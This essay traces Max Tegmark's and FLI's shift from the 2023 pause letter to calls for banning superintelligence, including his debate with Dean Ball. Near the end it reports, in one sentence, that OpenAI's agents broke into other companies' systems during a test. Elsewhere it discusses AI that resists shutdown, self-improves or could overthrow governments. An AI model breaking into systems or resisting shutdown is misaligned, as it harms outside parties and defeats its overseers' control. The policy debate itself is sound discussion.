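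The signers said they did not want a pause in AI development in general. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the demand concerned only a few companies and that people could keep using the systems already on the market. It also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA research after halting some of the experiments. Biotechnology flourished afterwards, so Asilomar is a good precedent for a short, partial halt. But the biologists had halted their own work, whereas FLI wanted governments to compel any lab that refused.

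No leading lab paused. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the labs, because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". In Semafor's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, he says his main goal was to make people "feel safe having the conversation" about whether to continue at full speed or slow some things down. He says many had been anxious but feared being called Luddite scaremongers.

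Tegmark had given people a little reason for that fear. In *Life 3.0* he called people who simply oppose AI "Luddites", and his fire comparison makes it sound silly to ask whether someone is for or against AI. With the letter, he was trying to make a closely related question respectable.

### The 2025 statement and the 2026 declaration

The Future of Life Institute released a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". It sets no time limit. Its definition of superintelligence is close to Tegmark's own, so the prohibition would not affect most present-day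 AI.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) counted 32,214 signatures soon after the release. FLI later reported 71,390 on the statement's website and 134,015 on FLI's list of open letters. The signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's press release on the statement, quotes Tegmark as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. In the poll he relied on, only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, and he seems to have counted everyone else as opposed to the race. The more relevant result is that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe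 and controllable.

A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire onward, had ever met the statement's two conditions. Fire certainly hadn't, which Tegmark can admit because he thinks fire was weak enough for people to learn from their accidents. The case for the statement therefore depends on his fire extinguisher argument, and the for-or-against comparison doesn't support it.

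FLI and a broad coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. One of its 33 principles repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence. Others would require off-switches on powerful systems and forbid designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The signers also want outside review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, safety tests for chatbots, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed.

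The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was by then campaigning publicly, and planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements about AI in five states, according to its *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026). In July Tegmark told Democracy Now! that there must be a "red line" against recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which then builds a better one still. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports that Tegmark also wants an "FDA for AI", modeled on the agency that approves medicines in the US. In September Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on American and British bills that would ban superintelligent AI.

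### Did he change his mind?

Tegmark's position has been fairly consistent. Someone who is for fire and against arson already accepts that the law should forbid some uses of fire. In 2018 he told VentureBeat that he hoped for an international agreement within ten years to ban certain offensive lethal weapons, modeled on the ban on biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were both stockpiling biological weapons in the late 1960s until, as he told the Boston Global Forum, a Harvard biologist persuaded Henry Kissinger, who persuaded Richard Nixon, to push for a treaty.

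He thought that weapons bans work largely through stigma. On the panel he said that a weapons program that can hire only third-rate scientists will probably do less harm. He didn't expect a treaty to stop every homemade killer drone. He told VentureBeat that the point was to prevent mass production, because mass-produced drones would spread like Kalashnikovs.

The precedent is less encouraging than he made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Progress toward a binding agreement on autonomous weapons has been slow. In September 2026, according to a notice from the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating one that November.

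Even a perfect weapons treaty would not settle whether Tegmark changed his mind, because banning biological weapons or killer robots does not require researchers to slow down. Biologists gave up weapons and went on to edit genes. In 2018 Tegmark wanted roughly the same for AI, with killer robots banned and everything else developed at full speed.

The 2023 letter is hard to reconcile with what Tegmark said about the marathon in 2017. It aimed to slow the growth of AI's power so that wisdom could catch up, which is the strategy he had called undesirable. He could reply that in 2017 he meant AI as a whole, while the letter concerned only the most powerful systems. FLI still used similar language in 2025, when Hardin wrote that the signers wanted controllable tools "rather than slowing down AI development". But Tegmark made no exception for the most powerful systems in his 2017 talk, which was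 about technology that might one day do everyone's job, so by 2023 he had changed his mind about slowing them down.

Tegmark has given a reasonable explanation for the change. When TIME asked him in September 2023 how the situation differed from what he would have predicted five years earlier, he said that AI's power had grown faster than he expected and regulation had progressed more slowly. He told Semafor that only three years before, most experts had thought AI was decades away from mastering language and common knowledge well enough to fool a person, and then GPT-4 arrived. Trying to gain wisdom faster is a good plan only while wisdom has a chance of keeping up with AI's power.

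He also stopped thinking that a slowdown was unrealistic. *The case for halting AI development*, a summary of his 2023 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, reports that he thought enough public pressure could slow what he called a "suicide race". These explanations concern what changed in the world. He doesn't say in any of them that he was wrong in 2017, although someone who had wanted a slowdown then would have had six more years to prepare one.

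### The debate with Dean Ball

Soon after the 2025 statement came out, Ball called it counterproductive and silly. Tegmark answered that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice, thezvi reports. They then held the long debate that The Cognitive Revolution published.

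Ball's main objection was that a law needs a definition, and that any definition of superintelligence would cover things people want. He imagined a model that sped up AI research and was better than anyone at mathematics, coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a model by about 2030 and did not consider it inherently dangerous. In practice, he said, lawmakers would allow GPT-6 and then ban GPT-7 because it sounded too scary.

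Tegmark said the law does not need to define superintelligence. It could instead list the harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the government, and make companies show independent experts that their systems won't cause those harms. The requirements would be light for a translation program and much heavier for a system that designs DNA.

Tegmark's example was thalidomide. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would not have stopped a drug that damages the kidneys, so regulators ask companies for evidence on side effects in general. He said incorrectly that thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is about 10,000 worldwide, and very few were American, because an FDA reviewer kept asking the company for better safety data and never approved the drug. The true story supports his argument better, because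 the reviewer kept the drug off the market without having predicted what it would do to babies.

This was a good answer about regulation, but it did not quite defend the statement, as Ball pointed out at the end. The statement requires strong public buy-in, which no drug company has to show. Tegmark expected much the same outcome, since he thought no company could yet make a convincing safety case for superintelligence, and he was content to wait 20 years for one.

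Ball also worried about who would control the regulator. He said he would not be particularly concerned if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether the next model would take over the world. But a panel that included union representatives, asked more vaguely whether a model might harm the economy, could block a model that would do a great deal of good. He argued that the FDA shows how old assumptions persist, because it built its trials around large groups of patients with the same disease, while modern cancer treatment increasingly has to fit one person.

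Tegmark agreed that regulation would get political. He proposed starting with a single light requirement: a quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government. The declaration that followed a few months later suggests that Ball had reason to worry. The declaration is a statement of principles, and such a broad coalition needs something for everyone, but a legislature would face the same pressures.

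Tegmark answered another objection less fully. Ball said nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. He said that under a ban, only an approved group could do that work, which would create a monopoly or even a worldwide government cartel. Tegmark mentioned that people like Senator Bernie Sanders feared superintelligence would give enormous power to a tiny group in San Francisco, but he did not explain how a ban would keep the approved researchers from gaining the same power.

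On China, Ball thought the United States would hurt itself by slowing down while others did not. Tegmark said that people confuse two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country can win with controllable tools, and the other is to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He was confident that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. That is plausible as long as the party shares his view that nobody can control superintelligence, but a government that believed it could control it would have a strong reason to race.

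The host, Liron Shapira, thought the whole disagreement was about risk. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments adopt nothing like an FDA for AI. Ball put the chance of catastrophe at around 0.01%, and later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously. This gap explains much of the disagreement, but someone who shared Tegmark's fears would still have to define what to ban and decide who may study it.

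### A law against arson or a ban on fire

Critics and journalists have misread FLI's demands as calls to ban all AI. TIME first reported that the 2023 letter called for a pause in all AI development and had to print a correction. In 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the new statement a "Stop AI" letter.

A law against arson forbids using fire for a particular purpose, but anyone may still light a stove. The bioweapons treaty similarly allows scientists to grow dangerous microbes for vaccines but not for weapons. A ban on superintelligence would apply regardless of purpose, so a company that built one to cure cancer would break the law, as would a company that built one to seize power. In this respect Tegmark is asking for something more like a ban on fire, and his own examples in the debate support this comparison. He said, for instance, that he may not start plutonium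 research in his lab at MIT, even if he promises to be careful.

Tegmark wants to ban only one part of AI, and some bans on fire are similarly limited. On hot, windy days, Australian fire authorities declare a total fire ban. Even careful people may not light a campfire outdoors, because in such weather a fire that escapes may be impossible to stop. People can still cook indoors, and the ban doesn't mean the authorities are against fire. The 2025 statement uses the same reasoning, and it too would lift the prohibition when conditions improve. However, fire authorities can measure heat and wind, and the weather usually changes within days. No instrument measures whether people can control a superintelligence, and if Ball is right about research, the ban could delay the work that would justify lifting it.

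Arson laws also depend on a gap between having fire and misusing it, and with an AI agent that gap may be very small. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test, before any customer had used them, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would have come too late. The FDA is therefore an imperfect model, since a drug company can make a new compound in its laboratory without asking the agency. Nuclear power, Tegmark's other example in the debate, fits better. He said a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor.

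His red line against recursive self-improvement would also apply before release, but it bans a method, and he had told Ball that the law should specify harms and leave the methods to companies. Recursive self-improvement would also need a definition. Ball pointed out that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers. Tegmark replied that a human had always been in the loop. A law based on that reply would have to define what counts as being in the loop, for instance whether it is enough for one engineer to approve changes that an AI has designed, tested and recommended.
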